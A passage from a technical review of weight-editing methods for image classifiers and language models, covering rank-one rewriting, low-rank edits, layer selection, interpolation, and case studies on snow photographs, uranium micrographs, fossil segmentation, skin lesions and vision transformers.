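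One possible remedy is to include blurred and noisy pictures when computing C, so that the update is also chosen to preserve the outputs for their keys. This would help only with the kinds of corruption the engineer included, and only where the layer's keys still separate the concept from other things.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* describes a related problem with the edited key. If part of this key lies outside the directions that the existing keys cover, C has no information about that part, and the update can disturb what the layer already does. Yang and colleagues therefore concentrate on faults that a model has learned from its training pictures, such as a backdoor, which an attacker creates by adding a small pattern to some of those pictures and mislabeling them. The model was trained on pictures with and without the pattern, so the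 existing keys should include those for both.

### Is the memory direction necessary?

Rewriting restricts the update to rank one and fixes its direction in advance as C⁻¹k∗. If rewriting preserves robustness better than unrestricted training, either restriction could be responsible.

To separate the two, Brown and colleagues used the version of their snow edit that limited the rank but let training find the direction. They call this direct low-rank editing:

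W′ = W + UVᵀ

U and V are matrices with a few columns each, or one column each for a rank-one edit. Training adjusts both, using the same exemplars and goal as in rewriting.

The table compares the three ways of editing the last convolutional layer of VGG16. The numbers are for weights arranged as a matrix with 4,608 rows and 512 columns, following Bau and colleagues.

| Method | Direction of the change | Numbers that training adjusts |
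|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted training of the layer | Any number of directions | 2,359,296 |
| Direct low-rank editing, rank one | One, found by training | 5,120 |
| Rewriting | One, computed from C and the keys | 4,608 |

Direct low-rank editing is almost as constrained as rewriting, so a large difference between their results would suggest that the choice of direction matters. A large difference between direct low-rank editing and unrestricted training would suggest that the rank restriction matters.

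In the first version of their paper, Brown and colleagues attribute much of rewriting's effectiveness to the low rank. In the main text of the July 2023 revision, they attribute some of it to the low rank, although an appendix keeps the stronger wording. Their results are therefore evidence that a low rank helps, but they don't show that the direction C⁻¹k∗ is unnecessary.

This test did not include classes that supply no exemplars, and the direction could still matter for them. When training is not restricted to a fixed direction, it might learn one that depends on details of the few cars in the exemplars and works less well on scooters. The direction in rewriting also comes from those cars, but C reduces the weight of features that vary a lot across the layer's keys. Testing both methods with exemplars from a single class would show whether this matters.

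### Aged uranium under another microscope

In a later experiment, a low-rank edit helped without using C or pairs of original and altered pictures. Brown, Nizinski and colleagues (2024), in *Model editing for distribution shifts in uranium oxide morphological analysis*, edited a classifier that uses electron microscope images to identify how a uranium ore concentrate was made. Heat and humidity change the surface of the particles during storage, so a classifier trained on fresh material can fail on aged material. The edit had to correct this distribution shift.

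The experiment compared three methods of training the classifier on new images with their correct labels. One changed all the weights, another changed a single layer freely, and the third added a rank-two update to a single layer. For each method, half of the new images were used to train the edit and choose its settings, and the other half to test it.

The classifier, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Small, was 97.9% accurate on the original validation images. Brown, Nizinski and colleagues discarded every run that lowered this figure by more than 1.5%. No run that changed all the weights met the limit. They then relaxed the limit to 7%, which allowed more than four times as many mistakes on the original images as before editing. Even then, changing all the weights tended to give worse results than the other two methods.

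The main test used material aged for up to 60 days in daily cycles of heat and humidity. The rank-two edit did 15% better than free training of one layer on material aged for 43 days, and 44% better on material aged for 54 days. It also did up to 27% better on ages not used for the edit. Both methods trained on the same labels and neither used C, so the limit on rank is the most likely reason for the difference.

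The edits generalized better to shorter aging periods than to longer ones, and especially poorly between the 60-day images and the others. An edit trained on 60-day images did reasonably well on other 60-day images but not on younger material, and edits for younger material helped little at 60 days. A different scientist had taken the 60-day images, and Brown, Nizinski and colleagues suspect that the edits had partly adapted to brightness and contrast instead of the particles' surfaces.

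A second test used images of the original materials taken with a different microscope and detector. All the edits improved accuracy only modestly, although the low-rank edit again tended to do best under the stricter limit. The paper suggests including images from several detectors when training an edit. For the snow edit, the equivalent would be exemplars from several cameras and in different light, so that the edit depends less on how one photograph was taken.

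### Choosing a layer

The choice of layer affects which other pictures an edit reaches, because each layer responds to different features. Early layers respond to edges and simple textures, which occur in almost every picture, so an edit there could affect many unrelated objects. Later layers separate objects better, but blur removes some of the detail, so their keys may no longer match the ones the edit was designed for.

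Santurkar and colleagues found that rewriting later layers of VGG16 corrected more errors. Brown and colleagues then found that the choice of layer also affects how much robustness the model loses. The layer that corrects the most errors may not be the one that preserves the most robustness, so an engineer has to measure both.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* reports that rank-one edits to different layers of a ResNet-18 gave very different results and that no single layer was always best. Yang and colleagues propose a way to choose a layer before making any edit:

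1. Take a corrupted picture and its clean copy, and blend one gradually into the other.
2. At each layer, estimate how much each feature contributes to the resulting change in the prediction. The contributions in every layer add up to the same total, which makes the layers comparable.
3. Combine these contributions with C⁻¹k∗, the direction that the edit would use in that layer.
4. Edit the layer with the highest score.

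The score estimates how quickly a small edit in each layer would reduce the error. It relies on a first-order approximation, in which the effect is proportional to the size of the edit. This may not hold for a large edit.

The score also predicts only how much an edit helps the picture that needs correcting. Two layers might have similar scores even though editing one would harm the classifier's performance on blurred photographs far more than editing the other. An engineer could use the score to choose a few layers, then test an edit to each on shifted pictures.

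### Applying part of an edit

When an edit works but does too much damage, a user can apply only part of it by mixing the layer's original and edited weights, as in the snow experiment. Brown and colleagues call this 1-layer interpolation, and a is the share of the edited weights:

new weights = (1 − a)W + aW′

Larger values of a helped on the snow photographs but generally hurt on ImageNet, so the best value depends on how much ImageNet accuracy a user will give up for better results on snow.

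The mixture equals W + a(W′ − W), so a scales the change to the weights. At half strength, each key's output before the layer's nonlinear steps moves half as far as it does under the full edit. The total squared disturbance, which the rewriting formula minimizes, falls to a quarter. This is one reason to expect that a partial edit could keep a useful share of the benefit while doing less damage.

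Labels change less smoothly, because the classifier reports only the class with the highest score. Suppose that for a picture of a school bus on snow, "school bus" scores 1.5 points lower than "snowplow", and the full edit would raise its score by 4 points relative to "snowplow". If the scores change in proportion to a, the label becomes correct once a is above 0.375. Suppose another picture is labeled correctly by a margin of 2 points, and the full edit would reduce this margin by 2.5. Its label becomes wrong once a is above 0.8. Any value between 0.375 and 0.8 gives both pictures the right label.

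If the second picture's margin were only 0.5 points, its label would become wrong at a = 0.2, before a was large enough to correct the bus. No value of a would then work for both pictures. Changing a makes the whole edit weaker or stronger but doesn't change which keys it affects most, so it can't fix an edit that doesn't distinguish the concept from something else.

Ilharco and colleagues mixed all of CLIP's weights in the same way. Mixing the weights of a single layer is easier to analyze because the layer's input stays the same, so its output before the nonlinear steps changes linearly with a. If two successive layers change, the first also alters the input to the second, so the result depends on a² as well as a, even without any nonlinear steps.

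Trying a new value of a requires only another round of labeling, with no further training. If an engineer chooses a using only sharp photographs, the value could be too high for blurred ones, so the photographs used to choose it should include the kinds of shift that will occur in use.

The mixtures also allow a fairer comparison of editing methods. Suppose rewriting raises accuracy on snow by 10 points and unrestricted training raises it by 15. We can reduce *a* for unrestricted training until it also gains 10 points, then compare how much damage each method does.

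### What happens when language models are edited

Researchers have studied side effects more extensively in language models, where they use the same kind of update to change facts. ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes one fact with a rank-one update to a single layer. Their later method, MEMIT, spreads the changes for thousands of facts over several layers. According to *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing* (2026), methods that select a layer and make a low-rank change to it are widely adopted.

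Ma (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, found that edits to language models performed significantly worse when prompts were rephrased in ways that are common in practice. The snow edit similarly lost its effect on blurred photographs. In both cases, the new input may produce a key that differs from the one used for the edit. Ma also found that popular facts were harder to edit. It isn't known whether a concept that appears in many training photographs, such as grass, is harder to rewrite than a rare one.

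An edit can also have effects that the usual tests don't measure. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues studied five language models and found that editing the models' facts could amplify biases related to race, geographic origin and gender. A classifier edit could have similarly uneven effects. For example, changing how a model processes clothing might reduce accuracy mainly for styles of dress common in one part of the world. Average accuracy and ImageNet-C might not show this, so a test would need pictures grouped by region.

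Choosing which layer to edit is difficult in language models too. Researchers often use causal tracing, which disrupts a model's processing of a prompt and then restores some activations to see which ones bring back the answer. According to *But is it really in Rome*, an investigation of ROME, the results point to several consecutive layers rather than a single one that holds the fact. Image classifiers don't process a sentence word by word, so *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* uses the score described above instead of causal tracing.

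Language models also show what can happen when people make many edits to the same weights. Suppose an engineer edits the output for key k₁ and later edits the output for k₂. The second edit also moves the output for k₁, by the ratio ρ(k₁) times the change it makes for k₂, which can partly undo the first edit. If the ratio were 0.05, one later edit would hardly matter. But if 100 later edits all had this ratio and moved the output for k₁ by the same amount in the same direction, together they would move it five times as far as each one moves the output for its own key.

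*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* connects the accumulated damage to the matrix's condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. When this ratio is high, a small error in some inputs can cause a large relative error in the output. As edits accumulated, the condition number grew substantially and the models' general abilities declined. The paper proposes shrinking the strongest components of the accumulated change, whereas interpolation shrinks all components by the same proportion. The two approaches are equivalent for a single rank-one edit, which has only one component.

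The condition number needs a different interpretation when an edit makes a classifier treat snow as road. In the linear case, a fully successful edit gives the keys for snow and road the same output, so the matrix maps the difference between the keys to zero. Its condition number is then infinite, even though the edit has done what the engineer intended. At half strength, half of the original difference between the outputs remains, and later layers can still use it.

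For a classifier with many edits, a high condition number could reflect intended changes, accidental damage or both. Santurkar et al. and Brown et al. evaluated each edit individually, so their results don't show how well a snow edit would work after later edits to wheels, grass and printed words. An engineer who makes several edits to one classifier should retest the earlier ones after each new edit, on blurred images as well as sharp ones.

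## Separating fossils from rock: successes and failures in a small scientific dataset

Panigrahi, Manzuk and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Data-Efficient Fossil Segmentation via Model Editing*, edited a segmentation model that outlines fossils in photographs of rock. They had only six annotated photographs to train it with. One kind of edit made the outlines more precise but less complete, and the others made them worse. When they applied several edits to the same model one after another, the last one largely determined the result.

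### Two hours per photograph

The fossils are archaeocyathids, extinct sponges that built reefs about 515 million years ago. Geologists need 3D models to study their shape, but the fossils are too delicate to remove from the rock. Instead, geologists grind away a thin layer of rock, photograph the new surface and repeat. They then stack the outlines of the sponges from all the photographs to make the 3D model.

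*Improving Fine-Grain Segmentation via Interpretable Modifications* (2022), an earlier version of the research, reports a stack of 3,454 photographs. Outlining the sponges in one photograph takes about two hours, so the whole stack would take almost 7,000. Panigrahi and colleagues annotated ten photographs and used six of them for training.

The researchers started with a Mask R-CNN already trained on ImageNet and COCO. This type of network finds individual objects and outlines each one. They trained it further on the six photographs, but its outlines were still not precise enough.

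Three scores describe each outline. Precision is the share of the outlined pixels that belong to the fossil. Recall is the share of the fossil's pixels that the outline covers. Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the number of pixels in both the fossil and the outline by the number in at least one of them. If a fossil has 100 pixels and the model outlines 80, of which 72 belong to the fossil, precision is 0.90, recall is 0.72 and IoU is 72/108, or 0.67.

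### Painting the photographs

To find out what confused the model, Panigrahi and colleagues altered the photographs. They first painted every sponge the color of the red mud that surrounds the fossils. The model should then have found no sponges, but it still outlined large areas of calcimicrobe, another kind of fossil, as sponge.

Next, they painted everything except the sponges in the mud color. Across the 443 sponges in the six training photographs, average precision rose from 0.78 to 0.89, recall from 0.78 to 0.86 and IoU from 0.63 to 0.78. The model could therefore separate sponges from plain mud, and the other material in the rock had caused some of its errors.

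The other weakness was that the sponges don't all look alike. Some have a visible porous texture, while others are full of red mud and blend into the background. Average recall was 0.67 for the porous sponges but 0.25 for the mud-filled ones. When Panigrahi and colleagues covered every sponge with copies of a porous patch, average recall over all sponges rose from 0.77 to 0.87, and IoU rose from 0.63 to 0.66.

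These gains probably overstate what a better model could achieve on ordinary photographs, because the painting follows outlines drawn by people and can leave a sharp edge where the model should draw its own outline.

### Treating everything else as mud

The first edit was meant to make the model process everything except the sponges as red mud. The model does better on the painted picture than on the original photograph, so the keys come from the original and the values from the painted version, the reverse of the snow edit.

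Panigrahi and colleagues used the same number of steps and the same step size as for the snow edit, again without a mask. But they edited five layers instead of one, because their network produces activation grids at several resolutions to find objects of different sizes. The edit needed no new annotations, since the existing outlines showed which pixels to paint.

They tried each of the six training photographs as the exemplar and tested the edited models on the other four annotated photographs, which contain 215 sponges. The table shows the results, including those of the later edits described below, for the photograph they call C, which gave the highest precision.

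| Edit based on photograph C | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Everything except sponges to mud | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Sponges to porous texture | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Both in a single edit | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Mud edit, then texture edit | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Texture edit, then mud edit | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

With each of the six photographs, the mud edit raised precision, to between 0.87 and 0.91, but lowered recall and IoU. For a sponge of 1,000 pixels with exactly average scores, the original model would correctly mark 750 pixels as sponge and wrongly mark about 122 others. The edit based on C would reduce the wrong pixels to about 62, but it would also reduce the correct ones to 630.

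Panigrahi and colleagues accept the lower recall because they would rather miss a few sponges than include other fossils. Wrongly included material distorts measurements of the 3D model and misleads researchers about the reef's structure. However, lower recall also means that the model covers less of each sponge on average. If the lost pixels lie along the edges, the branches in the 3D model will look too thin.

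### How strong is the evidence?

After the edit, the scores vary widely from sponge to sponge, with standard deviations of 0.12 for precision, 0.26 for recall and 0.27 for IoU. This spread means that some outlines cover less than 40% of a sponge while others cover nearly 90%, so a geologist can't assume that a typical outline has the average quality.

The averages are less uncertain than these figures may make them seem. If the 215 sponges were independent, the standard error would be about 0.01 for precision and 0.02 for recall, so both changes would be too large to be due to chance. But the sponges come from four slices of one rock, and the same sponge can appear in more than one slice. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the edit would work on another rock. Panigrahi and colleagues also used the same four test photographs to identify C as the best of the six photographs, so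 its score is probably slightly too favorable.

A bigger problem is that the precision score leaves out predicted outlines that aren't matched to a real sponge. Panigrahi and colleagues match each real sponge to the predicted outline that fits it best and average over the matched outlines only. If the model outlines a calcimicrobe far from any sponge, the score doesn't fall. The higher precision shows that the outlines of sponges contain less foreign material, but the model may still find as many false sponges. Counting the outlines that contain no sponge would test this directly.

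A simpler method may also have the same effect on precision and recall. A segmentation model usually assigns each pixel a probability, and an engineer can shrink its outlines by raising the probability required to include a pixel. This tends to raise precision and lower recall without editing the model. The mud edit would be clearly useful if it kept more of each sponge than this adjustment does at the same precision, but the published comparison doesn't include the adjustment.

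### Mud-filled sponges

The second edit was meant to make the model process every sponge as if it had the porous texture. Panigrahi and colleagues had found that painting this texture onto the photographs helped, but none of the six edits improved any average score on the test photographs. IoU fell from 0.63 to between 0.52 and 0.59.

Using less of the texture reduced the damage but produced no benefit. Painting a single mud-filled sponge in photograph D changed almost nothing. Painting 18 of them lowered IoU to 0.61, and painting all the sponges lowered it to 0.55. With the mud edit, by contrast, painting more of the photograph had raised precision.

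The two versions of the paper explain the failure differently, and neither tests its explanation. The 2022 version suggests that mud-filled sponges may look too much like the mud around them. The 2023 version says the contrast between sponges and the porous texture is probably less vivid than the contrast between the other material and mud.

The two explanations predict different results. If the sponges already looked much like the porous texture, the edit would have little to change and should do little harm. If mud-filled sponges have nearly the same keys as mud, the edit would also make the model process some of the mud as porous sponge. Precision fell with all six photographs, which fits the second explanation better. One could check this by taking a mud-filled sponge as k∗ and calculating the ratio ρ(k) for the mud beside it. A value near 1 would support the second explanation.

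### Why painting worked and editing didn't

The table compares average IoU for painted photographs with average IoU after the corresponding edit. The painted results come from the six training photographs, and the edited results come from the four test photographs, with C used for the edit. The original model happens to score 0.63 on both sets.

| Change | IoU after painting the photographs | IoU after editing the model |
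|---|---|---|
| Everything except sponges to mud | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Sponges to porous texture | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.44 |

Painting can give a mud-filled sponge a new texture without changing the mud next to it, because a person has already outlined the sponges. An edited layer uses keys instead of outlines, so it can't separate a sponge from the mud beside it if their keys are the same.

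The mud edit has the same difficulty. It has to move calcimicrobes, other fossils and the platform under the rock towards mud without moving the sponges. Where a sponge resembles one of these, the edited classifier will probably process part of it as mud too, which would explain the lower recall.

The rest of the network receives the photograph only through the five edited grids, so if an edit made all five match those of the painted photograph, the model would draw the same outlines as it does for the painted photograph. But the edit that combined both changes made the outlines worse even on the photograph used to compute it. The layers had apparently not learned the substitution at all, so the problem went beyond a failure to carry over to new photographs.

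The mud edit partly learned its substitution. According to the 2022 version, precision on photograph C rose from 0.83 to 0.95 and IoU from 0.64 to 0.67, but recall fell from 0.77 to 0.70. On the four test photographs, precision rose less and IoU fell, so the edit lost some of its benefit on new photographs.

Such failures are easier to interpret when a successful edit is known to exist. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, introduced technical faults into vision models, such as flipped convolution kernels in a segmentation model. For each type of fault, they first checked that some change to the weights would restore nearly all of the lost performance. An AI agent then repaired 33 of 48 faulty segmentation and detection models, so it failed to find an available repair for the other 15. A painted photograph, by contrast, shows what the layers should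 produce, but there may be no change to their weights that produces it.

### The last edit wins

Applying the two edits in sequence didn't combine their benefits. When Panigrahi and colleagues made the mud edit first and the texture edit second, the scores were almost the same as for the texture edit alone. When they reversed the order, the scores matched those for the mud edit.

The same thing happened when they repeated the mud edit with different photographs. Editing with photograph A, then B, then C gave the same scores as editing with C alone. The main exception was A followed by B, which lowered recall to 0.39, compared with 0.59 for either photograph alone.

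Leaving out the mask may be part of the reason. Without one, each edit also sets targets for the regions that the painting didn't change. If those targets come from the unedited model, the texture edit trains the layers to process calcimicrobes as they did originally, which undoes the mud edit. A mask that covers only the sponges would remove the targets for calcimicrobes, although the new weights could still disturb the mud edit.

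Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that one photograph is sufficient. Santurkar and colleagues found that more exemplars generally helped in classification, but they used them all in a single calculation. Editing with one photograph after another differs because later edits can overwrite what the layers learned from earlier photographs. So the fossil results don't rule out a benefit from computing one edit from all six photographs.

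### Colored patches on skin photographs

Some later scientific work edits weights without replacing one concept with another. *HypoLoop* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) computes edits from measured prediction errors on 22 tasks. In one task, a model estimates the distance to every pixel in a photograph. Giving more weight to overestimates when fitting the edit reduced the relative error by 13.35% in cross-validation, compared with weighting all errors equally. Results varied across tasks and settings. On a chemistry dataset, one version of the method had 11.5% less error than the best competing method when the language model DeepSeek helped set it up, but 21.9% more when Claude did.

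*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* is closer to the fossil edits because it uses rank-one updates to replace one visual feature with another. Its classifier distinguishes benign from malignant skin lesions. Some benign lesions in the training photographs had colored patches next to them, so the classifier learned to treat a patch as evidence that a lesion is benign.

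Yang and colleagues covered the patches in ten photographs with skin copied from elsewhere in the same photograph. They then edited the classifier to process a patch as ordinary skin. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on benign lesions with and without patches, and on the whole test set.

| Method | Without patches | With patches | Gap | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.5% | 87.5% | 26.0 points | 79.0% |
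| Fine-tuning, 10 cleaned photographs | 62.0% | 83.0% | 21.0 points | 79.5% |
| Fine-tuning, 20 cleaned photographs | 53.0% | 64.5% | 11.5 points | 80.5% |
| Rank-one edit to the final layer | 60.0% | 64.5% | 4.5 points | 79.5% |
| Rank-one edits to automatically chosen layers | 61.0% | 62.5% | 1.5 points | 80.0% |

After the edits to automatically chosen layers, the classifier correctly labeled far fewer benign lesions with patches. This was the intended result, because many of the earlier correct labels depended on the patch. Fine-tuning on 20 photographs also narrowed the gap in accuracy between benign lesions with and without patches, but it made the classifier worse at recognizing those without.

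A bright patch looks very different from skin, so its key is probably much easier to separate than a mud-filled sponge's. The classifier was also trained on many lesions without patches, and it already had a suitable output for the bare skin that the edit put in place of the patch.

These figures don't cover the most dangerous mistake, which is to label a malignant lesion benign because a patch is beside it. The patches in this dataset appear with benign lesions, so to measure this mistake, someone would have to add patches to photographs of malignant lesions and count how many the classifier misses before and after the edit.

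## Editing by selected weights, class directions and learned features

To edit the fossil and skin-lesion models, a person first had to find out what caused their errors and paint over it in photographs. An engineer often knows less than this, and may have only one mislabeled photograph or a class that the model handles badly in a particular setting. Three later methods start from this kind of information. All three work on vision transformers, which many newer image classifiers use instead of convolutional networks.

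### Where a transformer could hold a rule

Rewriting can treat the key at one location as the key for snow because a convolutional layer combines information only from neighboring locations. Vision transformers don't have this restriction.

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 196 patches and 12 blocks. In each block, an attention layer first passes information between patches, however far apart they are. A feedforward network then transforms each patch's vector separately. It multiplies the vector z by one matrix, applies a nonlinear step called GELU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

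FFN(z) = GELU(zW + b)W′ + b′

Each of these matrices takes a key and returns a value, so the memory view could apply to them too. But after several attention layers, the vector for a patch of snow may also carry information about the bus above it. The label comes from the class token, which has no location in the image. A rule that connects snow with snowplows could depend on the attention layers, the feedforward networks or both.

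In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched for the best layers to edit by trial and error. (This is not the group that edited the skin-lesion classifier.) They took 100 photographs of volleyball that ViT-B/16 had labeled "basketball" and fine-tuned either the feedforward networks or the attention layers in three consecutive blocks at a time. Changing the attention layers disturbed unrelated predictions more than changing the feedforward networks did. The feedforward networks in blocks 8 to 10 gave the best balance between correcting similar photographs and preserving unrelated predictions.

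The search covered one kind of mistake in one model, so the best place to edit may differ for other mistakes. Those three feedforward networks also contain about 14 million weights, far too many to adjust freely from one photograph without overfitting.

### A second network chooses the weights

Yang and colleagues therefore select a small part of these weights for each mistake. They judge an edit by three properties:

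- **Reliability:** the edited model gives the correct label for the image used in the edit.
- **Generalization:** it also gives the correct label for neighboring images that the edit didn't use. Neighbors are images with similar content, such as members of the same category.
- **Locality:** its predictions for all other images stay the same as before.

To choose the weights, they train a second network, called a hypernetwork.

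1. Take an ordinary photograph and record the model's predicted probabilities. Then paste a patch from an unrelated photograph over part of it. The patch covers between about 5% and 33% of the picture.
2. Give the hypernetwork the model's class-token vector for the mixed picture. It returns a mask, which in this method marks the rows and columns of the weight matrices that an edit may change.
3. Adjust only the marked weights for five steps, so that the prediction for the mixed picture moves back towards the prediction for the original.
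4. Improve the hypernetwork, rewarding masks that restore the prediction and mark few weights.
5. When the model later mislabels a real photograph, use the hypernetwork to produce a mask, then fine-tune the marked weights on that photograph and its correct label.

The pasted patch stands in for an unexpected background or object. Training the hypernetwork takes about nine hours on one graphics card, and the same hypernetwork is then reused for every later mistake.

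A threshold determines how many weights an edit may change. At the strictest setting Yang and colleagues tested, the limit was 0.83% of the model's weights, or roughly 700,000. Rewriting can alter every weight in a layer, but only along one direction, whereas a sparse mask limits which weights change but does not restrict their new values.

### Volleyballs, ambulances and oil paintings

For the test, Yang and colleagues collected 2,354 photographs from Flickr that ViT-B/16 mislabeled. They looked for photographs on which its predictions differed most from a stronger model's, and two of the researchers checked the labels. They sorted the photographs into 16 groups by type of error, such as ambulances labeled as minibuses or cheeseburgers labeled as plates. The researchers also added 860 computer-generated oil paintings and 1,092 generated pictures of objects under stage lighting.

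Each edit used one image from a group, and the other images in the group tested generalization. The locality test used 2,071 pictures on which the model was unsure, because most ImageNet pictures are so easy that a moderately harmful edit wouldn't change the labels the model gives them. This test is therefore more sensitive than the limit on lost ImageNet accuracy that Santurkar and colleagues used.

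Most methods corrected nearly 100% of the images used for editing. Few had both good generalization and good locality, and the learned masks combined the two best. Yang and colleagues present the main results as curves, so the exact size of the advantage is unclear.

An edit could also do well on the 16 groups of photographs just by favoring one label. Every photograph in the volleyball group has the same correct label, so an edit that raised the score for "volleyball" on any picture of a ball would appear to generalize well, and only the locality test could reveal the problem. The generated groups are a harder test. The oil paintings cover 22 classes, so an edit made with a painted stingray must also help with a painted wine bottle.

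Yang and colleagues didn't run the method of Santurkar and colleagues. They object that it requires someone to know the new concept, where it appears in the image and which concept to map it to. Rewriting worked better without a mask, so the need to know the location is less of an obstacle than their objection suggests, but a person still has to prepare the altered image.

The closest method in Yang and colleagues' comparison was ROME, the rank-one edit for language models. It used earlier training data to protect other predictions, but showed little promise on vision transformers. They applied ROME to the last block and their own method to the blocks that had done best in their search, so the choice of block may explain some of the difference. LoRA, which adds low-rank matrices to the attention layers, preserved unrelated predictions but generalized poorly. Neither result shows how well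 a rewrite computed from a pair of pictures would work on a vision transformer.

They also compared the learned masks with random masks of the same size. The random masks did significantly worse when an edit could change less than 1.65% of the model's weights. With looser limits, much of the benefit may come from changing fewer weights.

Masks for photographs in the same group overlapped much more than masks for different groups, and averaging the masks from two or three photographs improved the edit. The hypernetwork therefore seems to respond to something the mistakes have in common. But the mask doesn't show what that is, so an engineer who corrects a volleyball photograph still doesn't know whether the ball, the players or the sports hall caused the mistake.

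### Many corrections in one medical model

A hospital would need to correct a classifier's mistakes on more than one image. In *X-Edit*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used learned masks as a baseline for correcting mistakes in medical image classifiers. The table compares these masks with ordinary fine-tuning and the X-Edit method. Each cell gives the mistakes corrected and the percentage-point change in accuracy on separate test images.

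| Images | Fine-tuning | Learned masks | X-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 14 of 14, −0.94 | 12 of 14, −3.27 | 14 of 14, −0.36 |
| Skin lesions | 93 of 93, −4.04 | 77 of 93, −28.38 | 92 of 93, −1.00 |
| Retinas | 38 of 38, −3.50 | 27 of 38, −9.25 | 38 of 38, −0.50 |
| Liver fibrosis, second task | 8 of 8, −56.74 | 1 of 8, 0.00 | 8 of 8, −4.25 |

On another liver task, the learned masks corrected six of 11 mistakes but lowered accuracy by 33 points. Good locality after one edit evidently doesn't guarantee good locality after 93 edits. Yang and colleagues designed their method for a single correction and listed larger batches as future work, so these results show how it performs outside its intended use.

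X-Edit changes the weights with a formula similar to the one for rewriting. First, Liu and colleagues use causal tracing to find the three layers that most affect the correct label of a mislabeled image. They then collect the keys of 500 correctly labeled training images, called anchors, and allow only changes that leave the outputs for these keys the same:

ΔW P K₀ = 0

K₀ contains the anchors' keys, and P removes from the edit every direction in which those keys have more than a negligible component. In rewriting, C penalizes changes in common directions, while P prevents them. If keys have 768 entries, 500 anchors can rule out at most 500 directions, which leaves at least 268 for edits.

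The guarantee covers only the anchors, so accuracy can still fall on new patients. On the second liver task, it fell by 4.25 points, or six of 141 test images. Using more anchors protected accuracy better but made mistakes harder to correct. Liu and colleagues count only corrections to the images used for editing, so their results don't show whether X-Edit helps with similar images.

### A direction for each class

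A model that people fine-tune for a new task learns to represent each of the task's classes differently. Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, record this shift in a class vector. They run images of class c through the model before and after fine-tuning, average the activations that enter the final layer, and subtract:

κ_c = average after fine-tuning − average before fine-tuning

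Suppose fine-tuning moves the average for the handwritten digit 3 from (1,1) to (4,1), so its class vector is (3,0). Adding −1.5 times this vector to a typical 3 moves it from (4,1) to (−0.5,1), past where it was before fine-tuning, and the model should no longer recognize it as a 3. Subtracting one class vector and adding another moves pictures from the first class towards the second.

Kim and Do apply such changes in two ways. The first adds the vector to the activations each time the model processes a picture. It needs no training, and a gate restricts it to pictures whose activations are similar enough to the average for the class. The second makes the change permanent. It adds the vector to the average activations of a few reference pictures of the class, then trains a small part of the last block until pictures of that class produce the resulting activations.

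Other classes should be largely unaffected because of a pattern called neural collapse. Late in training, the activations for each class cluster around that class's average, and the averages spread out evenly. A class vector is then nearly perpendicular to the averages of the other classes, with a cosine similarity of magnitude about 1/(k − 1) for k classes, or 0.11 for ten classes and 0.02 for 45.

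### Forgetting a class

To test this, Kim and Do made models forget one class at a time, repeating the test with the first five classes in each dataset. The table shows average results for permanent edits to ViT-B/32, a transformer that uses larger patches.

| Dataset | Forgotten class, before | Forgotten class, after | Other classes, before | Other classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.8% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
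| Satellite images of land use | 99.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 92.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.5% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Aerial scenes | 98.9% | 7.1% | 96.1% | 65.4% |
| Textures | 70.5% | 15.0% | 79.6% | 66.3% |

The edits worked almost perfectly on digits but did serious damage elsewhere. On aerial scenes, accuracy on the other classes fell by more than 30 points, although the formula for neural collapse predicts less interference for this dataset's 45 classes than for the ten digits.

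One likely reason is that the formula describes adding a vector to activations, while the permanent edit changes weights used for every picture. With ViT-B/16, adding the vector lowered accuracy on the other aerial scenes from 96.8% to 94.6%, and the permanent edit lowered it to 90.7%. The activation method also has its gate, although Kim and Do found that the method still worked without one.

The training settings also matter. In one test, a higher learning rate reduced accuracy on the remaining traffic signs to 60.3%, compared with more than 96% at lower rates.

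### Snowy roads and "iPod" notes again

Kim and Do reused both sets of real photographs from Santurkar and colleagues. For snow, they compared class vectors computed with and without it:

edit = λ(κ for the object in snow − κ for the object)

A negative λ removes the effect of snow, and a positive λ exaggerates it. The edit for the word "iPod" similarly uses objects with and without text.

The models already recognized ImageNet classes, so there was no later fine-tuning to measure. Kim and Do instead compared each trained model with one whose weights had only been initialized. An untrained network probably produces very similar averages for buses with and without snow. If so, those averages almost cancel, and the edit is roughly the trained model's average for buses in snow minus its average for buses without snow. Class vectors then come close to describing a concept, though only for one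 kind of object.

The table shows the average accuracy across classes. Direct matching is a baseline in which Kim and Do trained the model to match the activations of individual clean pictures. It is based on Santurkar and colleagues' idea but doesn't use their rank-one method.

| Test and model | Before | Direct matching | Vector added to activations | Vector mapped to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
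| Snow, ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 72.0% | 69.7% | 72.7% |
| Snow, ViT-B/32 | 53.4% | 73.9% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Snow, ViT-L/14 | 60.2% | 74.6% | 71.3% | 78.3% |
| "iPod", ViT-B/16 | 48.9% | 97.7% | 88.9% | 98.9% |
| "iPod", ViT-B/32 | 76.7% | 91.1% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| "iPod", ViT-L/14 | 38.9% | 87.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

Every version did far better than no edit. On snow, mapping the vector to weights beat direct matching by 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points. With roughly 100 test photographs, that is at most about four more correct labels, too few to establish which method is better.

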